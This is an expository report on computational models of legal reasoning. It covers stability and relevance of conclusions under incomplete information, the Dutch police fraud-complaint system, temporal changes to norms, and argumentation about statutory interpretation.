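For a seller who bought early enough, the two versions differ only when the file is silent.

| What the file shows | Living there is an exception | Not living there is a condition of the tax |
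| --- | --- | --- |
| the seller lived in the house | no duty | no duty |
| the seller never lived there | duty | duty |
| nothing either way | duty | no duty established |

Under the first version the seller has to provide evidence, and under the second the tax office does. Someone who represents the code must therefore put each condition in the right place, and tests on complete files won't reveal a mistake.

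The first version's default is reasonable for an official who has given the seller a chance to claim the exemption and now has to close the file, but bad for an adviser who could ask. An agent should therefore record whether each condition is true, false or not yet investigated, and apply the legal default only when it can't find out. People who write rules also find it hard to distinguish false from unknown. Scheffers, in *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement*, watched five researchers in AI and law, none of them an expert on fraud, build rules for classifying fraud reports in a 75-minute session in December 2025. One group got stuck on whether an unsupported statement was false or unknown.

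A code may provide a default for missing facts, for example by putting the burden of proving residence on the seller. No similar default covers norms that an adviser has failed to find, so an exemption the seller's adviser missed remains in force.

### Stability and relevance

Under step 5 of the procedure, the agent keeps asking questions while an answer could still change the result. Researchers at Utrecht University and the Netherlands Police have made this rule precise by defining two terms. A conclusion is *stable* if no further information can change its status, and a piece of information is *relevant* if it could help make the conclusion stable.

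Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, define both for a simple version of ASPIC+. It has defeasible rules, rebuttals and optional priorities, but no strict rules or undercutters, and nobody can attack an observed fact. A statement has one of four statuses:

- *Unsatisfiable*: there is no argument for it.
- *Defended*: it has a justified argument.
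- *Out*: it has arguments, but justified arguments defeat them all.
- *Blocked*: it has arguments, none of them justified, and at least one that no justified argument defeats.

The designer also lists the *queryables*, the statements that the agent could learn by asking or looking. A future theory is the theory the agent would have after adding some consistent set of queryables to its facts. A statement is stable-defended if it is defended in every future theory. The stable versions of the other statuses are defined in the same way.

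Since this version lacks undercutters, Tom's case needs a small rewrite, with the exemption as a stronger conflicting rule:

sells ⇒ pay

early, lived ⇒ ¬pay (takes priority)

At first Ann knows only that Tom sold the house. The statement "pay" is defended but not stable, because it would be out if he had both bought early and lived there. The minimal additions that would make it stable-defended are ¬early alone and ¬lived alone. The only minimal addition that would make it stable-out is early and lived together. A possible answer is relevant to a status if it belongs to a minimal addition that makes the statement stable with that status, so both of Ann's questions are relevant. When Tom says that he never lived there, "pay" becomes stable-defended and she can stop asking.

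The definition doesn't determine which relevant question Ann should ask first. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) introduces *strong relevance* for abstract argumentation. An uncertainty is strongly relevant if the agent has to resolve it whatever else it learns. Neither question is strongly relevant at the start, since a "no" to either would settle the matter. Once Tom has said that he bought early, the question about living there becomes strongly relevant.

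A conclusion can be stable even when the agent doesn't yet know which argument will support it. In an example from Odekerken and colleagues, a web shop presents itself as old and has a page on a review site, but few reviews. If it registered recently, it is suspect because it misrepresents its age. If it registered long ago, it is suspect because it should have more reviews. The agent doesn't need to look up the registration date, because the shop is suspect either way.

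### How to compute them

There are too many future theories for an agent to test stability by checking each one. Fifteen yes-or-no questions, each of which may also stay open, give 3¹⁵ (about 14.3 million) combinations. Odekerken and colleagues instead use answer set programming, in which a general-purpose solver searches for solutions to a set of logical constraints. The solver looks for a future theory in which the statement does not have the status in question. If none exists, the statement is stable.

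To test whether an answer q is relevant, they run two searches against each other:

1. Propose a consistent set of facts that includes the current facts and q.
2. Check whether the statement is stable given this set. If it isn't, the solver returns a larger set that serves as a counterexample. Rule out every subset of that larger set and go back to step 1.
3. If the statement is stable, remove q and check again. If it is no longer stable, q is relevant.
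4. If it is still stable without q, rule out every set that contains the proposed one and go back to step 1.
5. If no sets are left to propose, q isn't relevant.

To find out whether ¬lived is relevant to Tom's duty, the solver might propose the set {sells, early, ¬lived}. "Pay" is stable-defended given this set, but not given {sells, early} alone, since Tom might still turn out to have lived there. This one proposal is enough to show that ¬lived is relevant.

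The three tasks differ in worst-case difficulty. Working out a statement's current status takes polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Stability is coNP-complete. A single future theory can refute it and is easy to check, but all known methods of confirming it can take exponential time. Relevance is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a level harder, because the agent has to find a set of answers after which no further answers could change the statement's status. These results hold for grounded semantics, with or without last-link priorities. For abstract frameworks, which ignore the inner structure of arguments, Odekerken's overview in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) gives relevance as only NP-complete. But an abstract framework would not show that the web shop is suspect either way, because it treats uncertain arguments as though each could turn up without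 the others.

The run times reflect the difference in difficulty. Odekerken and colleagues used the Dutch police's actual fraud rules with 351 randomly chosen sets of facts, as well as synthetic rule sets in batches of 75. They allowed ten minutes and 32 GB of memory per problem. The sizes count a statement and its negation separately, and the times are means over the solved problems.

| Task | Rules and size | Without priorities | With priorities |
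| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| stability of all statements | police, 60 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| stability of all statements | synthetic, 2,500 | 0.4 s | 180 s |
| stability of all statements | synthetic, 5,000 | 1.0 s | 25 of 75 solved |
| relevance of one answer | police, 60 | 0.2 s | 0.4 s |
| relevance of one answer | synthetic, 90 | 21.8 s | 73 of 75 solved |
| relevance of one answer | synthetic, 150 | 13 of 75 solved | 13 of 75 solved |

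The slowest relevance problem on the police rules took 4.8 seconds without priorities and 13.6 seconds with them, which is tolerable in a conversation. But an agent can't run these algorithms on a whole legal system, so it has to retrieve a small set of norms first and then test relevance within that set.

### Fraud reports to the Dutch police

The police rules come from a system that has handled reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops, since September 2019. Odekerken, Borg and Bex, in *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry*, report 40,000 complaints a year. Complaints filed through the old web form often lacked relevant facts, so analysts had to contact complainants for them. For example, someone might report that a games console never arrived without saying whether they had paid for it.

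*Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024) describes how the new system works. The citizen writes an account in their own words, the software picks out facts by matching patterns in the text, and the citizen corrects any mistakes. The system then checks whether the available facts settle what should happen to the complaint. If they don't, it asks the relevant question with the highest priority and checks again. Once the result is stable, it gives its advice and a reason.

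The rule base contains 43 rules, 15 facts that the system can ask about and seven possible outcomes, such as accepting the complaint or passing it to a human expert. The top rule reflects the article on fraud in the Dutch criminal code. Some facts exclude each other. For instance, someone who ordered no package can't have received a fake proof of delivery. These exclusions cut the number of possible combinations of facts from 14.3 million to about 5.4 million and spare citizens some pointless questions.

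The developers built the system before the exact algorithms existed, so it estimates stability with an approximate method. In *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry*, Odekerken, Bex and colleagues (2022) proved that this method is sound, meaning that everything it classes as stable is stable. It can fail to recognise stability, as it did for 69 of 1,689 outcomes in the later tests on the police rules. The system then asks the citizen an unnecessary question, which is much better than stopping too early. A check takes 1.7 milliseconds on average.

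By the time of the thesis, people had used the system over 300,000 times. Analysts typically decide without regard to its advice, and they agreed with it on about 85 per cent of the submitted complaints. Some disagreements arise because the analyst sees the case later, when the police may know more about the web shop. But complaints that citizens dropped on the system's advice never reached an analyst, so the figure doesn't measure how often that advice was wrong.

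The general rules were fairly easy to write, but the exceptions were harder. For example, the police don't accept a fraud complaint until five days after the promised delivery date. When the developers extended the rules to attempted fraud, in which the buyer sees through the trick and doesn't pay, it was unclear whether the waiting period should still apply. They made progress by asking police experts what they would decide given sample sets of facts. Scheffers's participants likewise kept reconsidering which exceptions to write down, because each one made the system more complicated.

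### Stable answers from an incomplete norm base

Future theories add facts but keep the rules fixed. That suits the police, whose experts wrote and reviewed all 43 rules, but it is dangerous for an agent that retrieves its own norms. Suppose such an agent is advising Luca and has found only n1. None of its rules depends on when he bought the house or where he lived, so "pay" is stable-defended as soon as he says he sold it. The agent would stop asking and tell him, wrongly, that no further information could change the answer. An agent that has searched less will tend to know fewer exceptions, find its answers stable sooner, and so look more certain.

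One remedy is to make the rules uncertain as well. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) studies versions of ASPIC+ that allow this. A designer can also get part of the effect with the police researchers' algorithms by adding a placeholder for an exception that the agent hasn't found:

unfound_exception ⇒ ¬pay (takes priority)

If "unfound_exception" is a queryable, "pay" can't be stable-defended until the agent has answered it. The agent does this by searching the code, while the client answers the other queryables. Ann's vague memory becomes an explicit question, and every norm the agent uses can have its own placeholder. But the agent still has to decide when it has searched enough to enter "no", and it can be wrong. A reasonable policy is to search longer when a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse. A tax payment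 that Luca can reclaim next year justifies less searching than the sale of the house.

### Relying on an expert

Tom didn't search the code himself. He relied on Ann, so his reason for believing that he has to pay is that she told him. Prakken treats reasoning from expert testimony as an argument scheme, a common pattern of defeasible reasoning that comes with critical questions about possible exceptions. In the report's notation, Tom's scheme might be:

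Expert(e, L) ∧ Asserts(e, O_L E_x PayTax) ⇒ O_L E_x PayTax

This conditional is one of Tom's beliefs about whom to trust, and no legislator enacted it. Its conclusion is a statement about the law, which is what triggers his policy of complying with the law. He can therefore form the intention to pay without seeing n1 or n2.

Tom can use the critical questions to find where the scheme can fail. Prakken's example is whether a witness was biased, and the same question could be asked about an adviser who earns a commission on whatever Tom does with the money. Tom should also ask whether Ann knows this country's tax law, whether she looked the rule up recently or answered from memory, and which facts she assumed. A bad answer to any of these undercuts his argument.

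Tom can check the last point best, because he knows the facts and Ann knows the norms. Ann depends on his answers as much as he depends on her search. If she tells him only that he has to pay, he can't notice a misunderstanding. If she adds that the exemption requires the seller to have lived in the house, he might remember that he spent his first summer there and ask whether that counts.

Suppose a second adviser, Bea, tells Tom that he owes nothing. If he trusts her and Ann equally, their statements rebut each other and neither is justified. His policy then gives him no intention to pay, which is a poor way to resolve the disagreement. He would do better to ask each adviser which norms she applied and which facts she assumed. If Bea cites an exemption that Ann hadn't found, Ann can check it, and if Bea assumed that Tom had lived in the house, he can correct her. He would learn less by counting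 the advisers on each side, since several may have missed the same exemption.

People who use the police system are in Tom's position, with software as the expert. The developers worked out the smallest sets of facts that lead to a rejected complaint and wrote an explanation by hand for each. One explanation is that the case is probably not fraud because the citizen bought from a trusted web shop. Odekerken cites an early experiment in which such reasons helped to increase citizens' trust in the system. Greater trust is a benefit only if the advice is right, but a citizen who reads the web shop explanation can at least object that the shop was a copy of the trusted one.

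An artificial agent that consults another agent about the law should ask for the conclusion, the norms behind it, the facts assumed, the date of the search and the places searched, all in a form it can process. It can then compare the assumed facts with its own and recompute the answer if one of them is wrong. If it receives only "yes, you must pay", it has to decide how far to trust the source.

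## Norms that are enacted, repealed and amended

An adviser's answer needs a date because the authority can later change the norms. So far N has been a fixed set, and someone had to rewrite an agent's norm base whenever a rule changed. At the end of his 2015 chapter, Sartor shows how an agent can instead infer which norms N contains from what the authority has done.

### How a norm gets into the system

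Kelsen distinguished static from dynamic systems of norms. A norm belongs to a static system because its content follows from a more general norm, as "Don't lie" and "Don't cheat" follow from "Be honest". A norm belongs to a dynamic system because somebody with the power to create norms created it. The five-year period, for example, is part of Ann's tax code because the legislator enacted it.

The legislator's power comes from a higher norm, such as a constitution, and the power to make that constitution may come from an earlier one. Kelsen stopped the regress with a basic norm, roughly that people ought to follow the first constitution. Nobody enacted this norm, but lawyers presuppose it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), replaced it with a social practice. Judges and other officials share a *rule of recognition*, which they use to identify what counts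 as law, for example whatever Parliament enacts. No higher norm makes this rule valid. Hart compared asking whether it is valid to asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is itself correct.

On Hart's account, then, an institutional system rests on a social norm among its officials, a shared test for which norms belong to the system. The officials remember this test as people in a queue remember the norm of queuing. An agent that wants to identify the system's norms needs to remember only the test, and can then look up which norms pass it.

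### Deriving a smoking ban

Sartor represents such a test as a meta-norm, a norm that determines which other norms are valid. He also adds one strict inference rule, norm creation, to the rules of his argumentation system:

[Valid(φ)] ↦ φ, for any norm φ

In his example, N contains the meta-norm that whatever the legislator issues is valid, and the legislator (Leg) issues a ban on smoking. The agent reasons as follows:

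1. E_Leg Issued(O ¬E_x Smoke). This is a fact in C.
2. E_Leg Issued(φ) ⇒ Valid(φ). This is a meta-norm in N.
3. E_Leg Issued(O ¬E_x Smoke) ⇒ Valid(O ¬E_x Smoke). From 2 by specification.
4. Valid(O ¬E_x Smoke). From 1 and 3 by defeasible modus ponens.
5. O ¬E_x Smoke. From 4 by norm creation.
6. O ¬E_Tom Smoke. From 5 by specification.

If nothing defeats this argument, then according to N, Tom is not allowed to smoke. Only line 1 is new. The agent had the same meta-norm and inference rules before the legislator acted, so it has updated its view of the law by learning a fact. The programmer of the marketplace agent could likewise supply the meta-norm that whatever the operator posts on its rules page is valid, and the agent would add a fact for each posting. The agent would then cope with rules that nobody had thought of when the programmer wrote it. Someone would still have to translate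 each posting into a formula, and the derivation can't reveal a mistake in that translation.

The same steps cover delegated powers. Suppose the legislator issues a statute that lets the city council regulate smoking:

E_Council Issued(ψ) ⇒ Valid(ψ)

(A real statute would limit ψ to rules about smoking.) The agent applies lines 1 to 5 to this norm instead of the ban, and so adds it to the norms it can use. When the council bans smoking in parks, the agent repeats the steps with the council's act.

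The chain ends at the meta-norm about the legislator, which is in N from the start. The agent can't derive this meta-norm from the fact that the legislator issued it, because that derivation would already use the meta-norm. A program's designer has to choose the starting point, and Hart's account offers the more practical guidance, which is to find out what the system's courts and officials actually accept. When two bodies claim to be the legislature after a coup, the officials may disagree, and logic can't settle which meta-norm to start from.

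### Should norm creation be strict?

Sartor prefers a strict rule but allows that it could be defeasible, depending on what one means by validity. Strictness causes a problem in his example because he writes the ban as an unconditional formula, so lines 5 and 6 both result from strict steps. Suppose N also permits smoking in designated rooms, and Tom is in one. His permission can't attack line 6 directly. But if the system contains the transposed strict rules that ASPIC+ requires for consistency, the agent can reason backwards from the permission. Tom isn't forbidden to smoke, so it isn't true that everyone is, so the ban isn't valid. This conclusion rebuts line 4. Without priorities, Tom's permission would leave the agent unable to establish the ban for anybody.

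The solution for the ban on damaging others also works here. If the legislator issues ⊤ ⇒ O ¬E_x Smoke, the ban on Tom's smoking follows by defeasible modus ponens, and his permission attacks only that inference.

With this change, a strict rule is fine if "valid" means "binding in this case". Anyone who objects to the ban as a whole must then attack line 4. For example, a constitution may deny validity to laws that punish people for acts that were innocent at the time. *Governing Governance* (2017), which develops a formal framework for judging whether a rule change is legal, discusses this as a condition that depends on the effects of the change. In Sartor's notation, it could be an undercutter:

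PunishesPastActs(φ) ⇒ (E_Leg Issued(φ) ⇏ Valid(φ))

To apply it, the agent would have to add φ to N hypothetically and see whom it would make guilty.

Lawyers often use "validity" in a weaker sense, to mean that a norm belongs to the system. As Bae (2026) explains in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, legal theorists distinguish membership from applicability, which is whether courts and officials must apply the norm to a given case. A new law can belong to the system months before it applies to anyone. If Valid(φ) means membership, norm creation should be defeasible, so that "not yet applicable" can undercut it. But a repealed tax law still applies to sales made before the repeal, even though it no longer belongs to the system. The agent can't derive such a law from Valid(φ), whether norm creation is strict or defeasible. The agent needs dates, which Sartor leaves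 out for simplicity.

### What goes wrong without dates

In Sartor's model, a single act of issuing makes a norm valid for good. The obvious way to add repeal is another undercutter:

E_Leg Repealed(φ) ⇒ (E_Leg Issued(φ) ⇏ Valid(φ))

Suppose the legislator abolishes the tax on house sales before Tom has paid what he owes. The undercutter removes the tax altogether, so Tom's debt disappears, although legislators who abolish a tax usually still want what was already owed. If the legislator brings the tax back three years later in the same words, the agent will still treat it as repealed, because its facts don't show which act came last.

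The agent has to handle at least four kinds of change:

| Change | When the norm applies | Earlier conclusions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| delayed entry into force | from a date after its enactment | unaffected |
| repeal (abrogation) | until the repeal | usually stand |
| annulment | never, as if it had not existed | fall |
| retroactive enactment | from a date before its enactment | may change |

Repeal and annulment can be hard to distinguish in practice. In an example from Governatori and Rotolo's *Changing Legal Systems*, a norm in force in 2006 counts people with an annual income below €5,000 as needy, and another norm entitles needy people to live in a council house for free. In 2007 the legislator lowers the limit to €3,000 and gives needy people medical aid. If the legislator annuls the 2006 norm, a woman who earns €4,000 was never needy and had no right to the house. If the legislator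 repeals it retroactively, lawyers may argue that she keeps the house but no longer counts as needy in 2007, and so gets no medical aid. The agent therefore has to decide separately whether each conclusion it drew from the old norm still holds.

### Rules with dates

Governatori and Rotolo (2010) extended defeasible logic to represent these changes, building on work they had published in 2008. They treat the law as a series of versions and give each rule two dates. With their notation slightly simplified, a rule looks like this:

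(A ⇒ B)^{1 January}@{1 December}

A rule might become part of the law in the version of 1 December but take effect from 1 January. It carries over into later versions unless something ends it. A rule has a delayed start if it takes effect after the date of the version that introduced it, and is retroactive if it takes effect before that date.

The tax on derivatives from the discussion of conflicting norms shows why the agent needs both dates. Prakken and Sartor describe a version of the case in which the exemption for hedges is retroactive. With invented dates, the rules are:

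m1: (SellsDerivative(x) ⇒ O E_x PayTax)^{1 January 2025}@{1 December 2024}

m2: (SellsHedge(x) ⇒ ¬O E_x PayTax)^{1 January 2026}@{1 July 2026}

A company sold a hedge on 10 March 2026 and asks whether it owes the tax. The agent proceeds in three steps:

1. Select the version of the law on the date of the question. On 10 June 2026, it contains only m1. On 10 August 2026, it contains m1 and m2.
2. Within that version, keep the rules in force on the date of the sale. Both m1 and m2 pass this test if they are in the version.
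3. Build the arguments. In June, only m1 applies, so the company must pay. In August, the rules conflict and m2 prevails because it is later and more specific, so the company owes nothing.

| Date of sale | Asked on 10 June 2026 | Asked on 10 August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 November 2025 | must pay | must pay |
| 10 March 2026 | must pay | no duty |

(Prakken and Sartor's text has the two regulations the wrong way round at this point, applying the exemption before its enactment and the tax afterwards.)

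If a rule changes after an agent applies it correctly in June, an auditor who checks the agent's answer in August needs the June version to see that it was correct. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) therefore recommends that machine-readable legal records hold two dates, one for when a provision applied to the act and one for the version in force at the time of the evaluation. The European Legislation Identifier, a public standard for describing legal texts, already distinguishes the date a norm enters into force from the date it becomes applicable, according to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026).

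For step 2, the agent must know which event counts. In the derivatives case it is the sale, but in Governatori and Rotolo's own example it is filing a tax return. From 1 January, people whose taxable income for the previous year exceeds $100,000 pay a top rate of 50 per cent, and on 15 February the legislator cuts the rate to 30 per cent. An employee passes the threshold on 4 January. If she files on 20 January her rate is 50 per cent, but if she files after 15 February it is 30 per cent, even though her income and the date she earned it are the same.

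### Removing a norm without removing too much

Logicians had a general theory of how to give up a belief before they began attaching dates to rules. AGM theory, named after Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, deals with belief sets, which contain everything that follows from their members. Contracting a belief set means removing a statement, along with enough others that those left no longer imply it. Governatori and Rotolo (2015) note in *Logics for Legal Dynamics* that changes in the law helped inspire this field.

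There are often several ways to contract a code. In an example of Prakken and Sartor's, a code contains O A and O B, and the legislator rejects their conjunction. Removing either duty would be enough. Alchourrón and Makinson choose by rank, and if the two norms rank equally, both are removed, because their method keeps only what all the best options have in common. This can remove too much. It might delete the whole tax on derivatives to make room for the exemption for hedges. Juliano Maranhão therefore proposed refining norms instead of deleting them, which here would mean limiting the tax to derivatives that aren't hedges.

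Governatori and Rotolo found a deeper problem. A belief set doesn't preserve the difference between norms, facts and conclusions. Suppose that high earners pay the top tax rate and that Nino is a high earner. The belief set contains both his high income and his duty to pay the top rate. If the agent learns that he earned less and removes the belief that he is a high earner, their reconstruction leaves a rule that the top rate applies whatever one earns, so correcting a fact about one person has changed the tax law in the agent's belief set.

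Losing track of what supports what also makes annulment go wrong. Take the woman with the council house, and suppose that a separate statute gives housing directly to people on low incomes:

h1: LowIncome ⇒ Needy

h2: Needy ⇒ CouncilHouse

h3: LowIncome ⇒ CouncilHouse

If a court annuls h1, she should lose the status of a needy person but keep the house, because h3 still supports her right to it. An agent that removes only Needy from its belief set correctly keeps CouncilHouse, but only by luck, because it would do so even without h3. An agent that removes Needy and everything that follows from it also removes CouncilHouse, even though h3 still supports it.

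The agent gets the right result if it deletes h1 from N and rebuilds its arguments. It can no longer derive Needy, but it can still derive CouncilHouse through h3. Logicians call this base revision because it changes the enacted norms rather than their consequences. Sartor's separation of C from N makes base revision easy.

Base revision suits annulment better than repeal. If the legislator only repeals h1, deleting it also removes the woman's status in the years before the repeal. After a retroactive change, the law as it stood in a given year differs from the law as it now applies to that year, and a single set of norms can't represent both. Governatori and Rotolo's temporal logic lets a conclusion carry over into later versions of the law after the rule behind it is repealed. For an annulment, they mark the rule's conclusion as void, along with any conclusions that depend on it, except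 those that another rule supports independently. In the example, Needy is marked void but CouncilHouse is not, because h3 independently supports it.

The temporal logic is considerably more complicated than base revision, and not every agent needs it. Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, softened the earlier conclusion by showing that, under some restrictions, base revision captures significant aspects of annulment and repeal. For a condominium's regulations, which rarely change retroactively, deleting and adding dated rules is probably enough.

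### Keeping a formal version current

All these methods assume that someone has told the agent which norm changed and how. Amending acts often give instructions for editing a law, such as replacing one number with another, rather than restating it. Bae cites a 2025 study by Prior and colleagues in which language models produced the exact amended text of German statutes in only half of single editing steps. Governments can spare agents this work by publishing rules as code. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that in 2020 the Department of Customer Service in New South Wales translated a new gaming regulation into code, which another agency used to build a compliance tool.

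*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), a benchmark for language models, includes implicit repeal among its seven relations between legal acts. In an implicit repeal, a later act replaces an earlier one without mentioning it, often by setting a new threshold or tax bracket. The agent has no explicit repeal to record, so it has to notice the conflict and prefer the later norm. To do this, it needs the date each norm was enacted rather than the date it learned of the norm, because it may learn of an old norm after a new one.

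An article number doesn't reliably identify a norm either. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) compares Vietnam's labour codes of 2012 and 2019. Of the 178 article numbers found in both, 155 have largely different text in the later code. Article 111, for example, governed annual leave in the 2012 code but governs weekly breaks in the 2019 code. An agent that had stored "Article 111" without a version would cite the wrong rule, and the citation would still look precise.

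Language models tend to choose the newer version of a law even when both versions are available. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Chinese court cases from around the introduction of the Civil Code in 2021. The models had to name the provisions that governed each case and the right version of each. All nine scored above 0.70 when the new code applied and below 0.25 when the older statutes did. They mostly had the knowledge but failed to use it, since they scored at least 0.88 when asked which statute a provision came from and above 0.80 on abstract questions about which law governs when. A short hint about the issue raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 0.14 to about 0.50, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 0.2.

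Stronger models alone may not solve this, since scores on general reasoning tests barely predicted success on the old-law cases. But the preference for new law may not be universal, as *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) reports mixed evidence for it. The paper also warns against relying on web search, which tends to favour recent law, and recommends that the system retrieve the text for the relevant day from a curated store of dated versions.

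Even the text in force on the relevant day may be the wrong law to apply, because a transitional provision can keep an older rule in effect for some cases. Bae wrote a program to decide whether a Korean company counted as a small or medium-sized enterprise, and compared its results with what listed companies disclosed in 10,901 annual reports. Korea replaced its test of size on 1 January 2015, but a transitional provision let firms that had qualified under the old test keep their status until 31 March 2018. A program that applied only the new test and the ordinary grace period agreed with 83 to 86 per cent of the disclosures for 2015 to 2017. Adding the transitional provision raised this to 89 or 90 per cent. The disclosures don't prove a company's legal status, but they are independent of Bae's reading of the law.

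Outdated amounts mattered much less. When Bae applied the 2025 revenue limits to the years 2015 to 2023, only 3.5 per cent of the decisions on size changed. In US income tax, however, where the amounts change every year, using the previous year's law altered the tax by at least 1 per cent on half of the test returns. Maintainers of a norm base therefore can't assume that the same part of the law needs the most attention everywhere.

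The Korean provision also shows why an agent can't assume that everything in a current document still applies. The official text of the decree still includes the provision at the end, years after it stopped having effect. An agent has to read the provision to learn that it ended in March 2018. Whether the firms it had protected could then claim an ordinary grace period depends on how one reads a single sentence in the provision.

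## When the wording of a norm does not settle the case

Even the right version of a rule can leave doubts about what its words cover, as the Korean decree does. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) gave the standard example, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart distinguished the core of clear cases from a "penumbra" of doubtful ones.

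Philosophers call this feature of words open texture, a term Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945. *The Dynamics of Open Texture* (Kendrick 2023) defines a term as open-textured if, for some object, neither people's use of the term nor any other fact settles whether the term applies to it.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, challenged the idea that a rule's wording settles even its core cases. He imagined a military truck in perfect working order used as a memorial in a park where vehicles are banned. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, explains that the truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for.

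### The missing premise

In the report's notation, the park rule is

p1: Vehicle(y) ⇒ O ¬E_x InPark(y)

Suppose Tom wants to take his bicycle, b, into the park. C contains Bicycle(b), but p1 requires Vehicle(b), which neither C nor p1 establishes. A constitutive norm such as Bicycle(y) ⇒ Vehicle(y), or one with the opposite conclusion, would settle the matter, but the council enacted neither.

Asking Tom for more facts doesn't help, because he can say what the bicycle weighs but not whether it counts as a vehicle under this rule. A carelessly designed program would fail to derive the prohibition, find a weak permission and tell Tom to go ahead, without detecting that the question was open.

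Fuller's truck is a different problem, because Vehicle(truck) seems to hold. Someone who wants to allow the memorial can add an undercutter for memorials or argue for a narrower reading of "vehicle". In *On the Open Texture of Law*, Schauer (2011) rejects Hart's claim that open texture makes legal rules necessarily defeasible. The model partly supports Schauer, because the doubt about bicycles would remain even if p1 were a strict rule, and a perfectly precise rule could still have exceptions.

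An early program by Anne Gardner could detect when the wording of a rule did not settle a case. *Argumentation in legal reasoning*, by Bench-Capon, Prakken and Sartor, describes how it handled offers and acceptances in American contract law. The program had legal rules and interpretation rules that linked them to the facts. It classed a question as hard if no interpretation rule linked the facts to the law, or if those that did gave conflicting answers.

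In a simplified example, a seller offers a carload of salt for cash on delivery, and the buyer replies "I accept" on a form that allows 30 days for payment. Under one interpretation rule, the words "I accept" count as an acceptance, but under another they don't if the terms differ. Whether the buyer has accepted is therefore a hard question. If a court prefers the second rule, that rule becomes a precedent with priority over the first, and the next case of this kind is easy.

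### How to argue for a reading

Gardner's program left many of the hard questions to its user. Walton, Sartor and Macagno (2016), in *An argumentation framework for contested cases of statutory interpretation*, show how an agent can argue about them. They start from canons, the traditional maxims that lawyers use to interpret texts, and turn each into a defeasible conditional. Slightly simplified, a canon that supports readings has the form

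Fits(canon, E, D, M) ⇒ BestInt(E, D) ≡ M

If reading expression E in document D as concept M fits the canon, M is the best interpretation of E in D. Negative canons have the same form but reject the reading. The last column of the table shows how people might use each canon in a dispute about bicycles.

| Canon | What counts | Possible argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary meaning | how a native speaker would understand the term | few people would call a bicycle a vehicle |
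| technical meaning | the term's technical sense, if the context is technical | the traffic code counts bicycles as vehicles |
| purpose | whether the reading serves a purpose of the norm | the rule is there to keep the air clean, and bicycles don't pollute it |
| precedent | how courts have read the term before | a court has already upheld a cyclist's fine |
| analogy | relevant similarity to things the term literally covers | a fast electric bicycle endangers walkers as a moped does |
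| a contrario | departure from the usual meaning, which counts against a reading | the council would have mentioned bicycles if it had meant them |

Each claim in the last column needs its own support, such as evidence of how people use the word. An opponent can rebut the reading by using another canon to argue against it, or undercut the original canon by arguing that it does not apply. In a case about the words "ordinarily residing with", an English court found that nothing in the context required a meaning other than the natural one. Walton and colleagues treat this finding as undercutting the canon of technical meaning, so another canon, such as purpose, could still support a technical reading.

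### Two readings of "loss"

Their main example is *Dunnachie v Kingston-upon-Hull City Council*. An employee claimed that his employer had dismissed him unfairly and so caused him humiliation and distress. The Employment Rights Act 1996 provides compensation for "loss". The employer said that this meant financial loss only, while the employee said that it included emotional loss. Two of the canons give these arguments:

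1. Reading "loss" in the Act as PecuniaryLoss fits ordinary language.
2. BestInt("loss", Act) ≡ PecuniaryLoss. From 1 and the canon of ordinary meaning.
3. Reading "loss" in the Act as PecuniaryOrEmotionalLoss fits technical language.
4. BestInt("loss", Act) ≡ PecuniaryOrEmotionalLoss. From 3 and the canon of technical meaning.

Lines 2 and 4 name different concepts, so they rebut each other. The employer can add that another section of the Act uses "loss" to mean financial loss, but another argument on the same side doesn't break the tie, because the same opposing argument rebuts each one.

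The employer also had a precedent in *Norton Tool v Tewson*, where the court had limited "loss" to financial loss. The employee had Lord Hoffmann's remark in *Johnson v Unisys* that the word could extend to emotional loss. The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick argued that this remark wasn't a binding precedent, because the decision in *Johnson* didn't depend on it and other courts hadn't followed it. These points defeat a premise of the employee's argument from precedent, so the argument fails without any need to rank the two cases. They don't affect line 3, so the conflict between ordinary and technical meaning remains.

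Sometimes the agent needn't resolve the conflict. A strict rule takes it from a reading to individual cases:

BestInt(E, D) ≡ M ↦ ∀x [E_D(x) ↔ M(x)]

Here E_D(x) means that x falls under the expression E as D uses it. If John lost €100 through an unfair dismissal and suffered no distress, he has a loss whether or not "loss" is read to include distress. Grounded semantics would leave this conclusion undecided, because each argument for it relies on a contested reading. Walton and colleagues therefore use preferred semantics and accept a conclusion that follows in every preferred set of arguments, even if different arguments support it in different sets. An agent can get much the same result by working through the case once for each reading and checking whether the answers agree. If John had suffered only distress, the answers would differ, and the agent would need a reason to prefer one reading.

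### Where the preference comes from

Such a reason can itself be the conclusion of an argument. According to the legal theorists Robert Alexy and Ralf Dreier, ordinary meaning has priority over technical meaning in criminal law. An agent could represent this as

CriminalLaw(D) ⇒ TechnicalMeaning < OrdinaryMeaning

That doesn't help with "loss", since employment compensation isn't criminal law. Italy's Court of Cassation faced a similar choice over the word *danno* ("damage") in the civil code, which courts had traditionally read as financial damage. It extended the word to cover damage to health, reasoning that health is a constitutional value.

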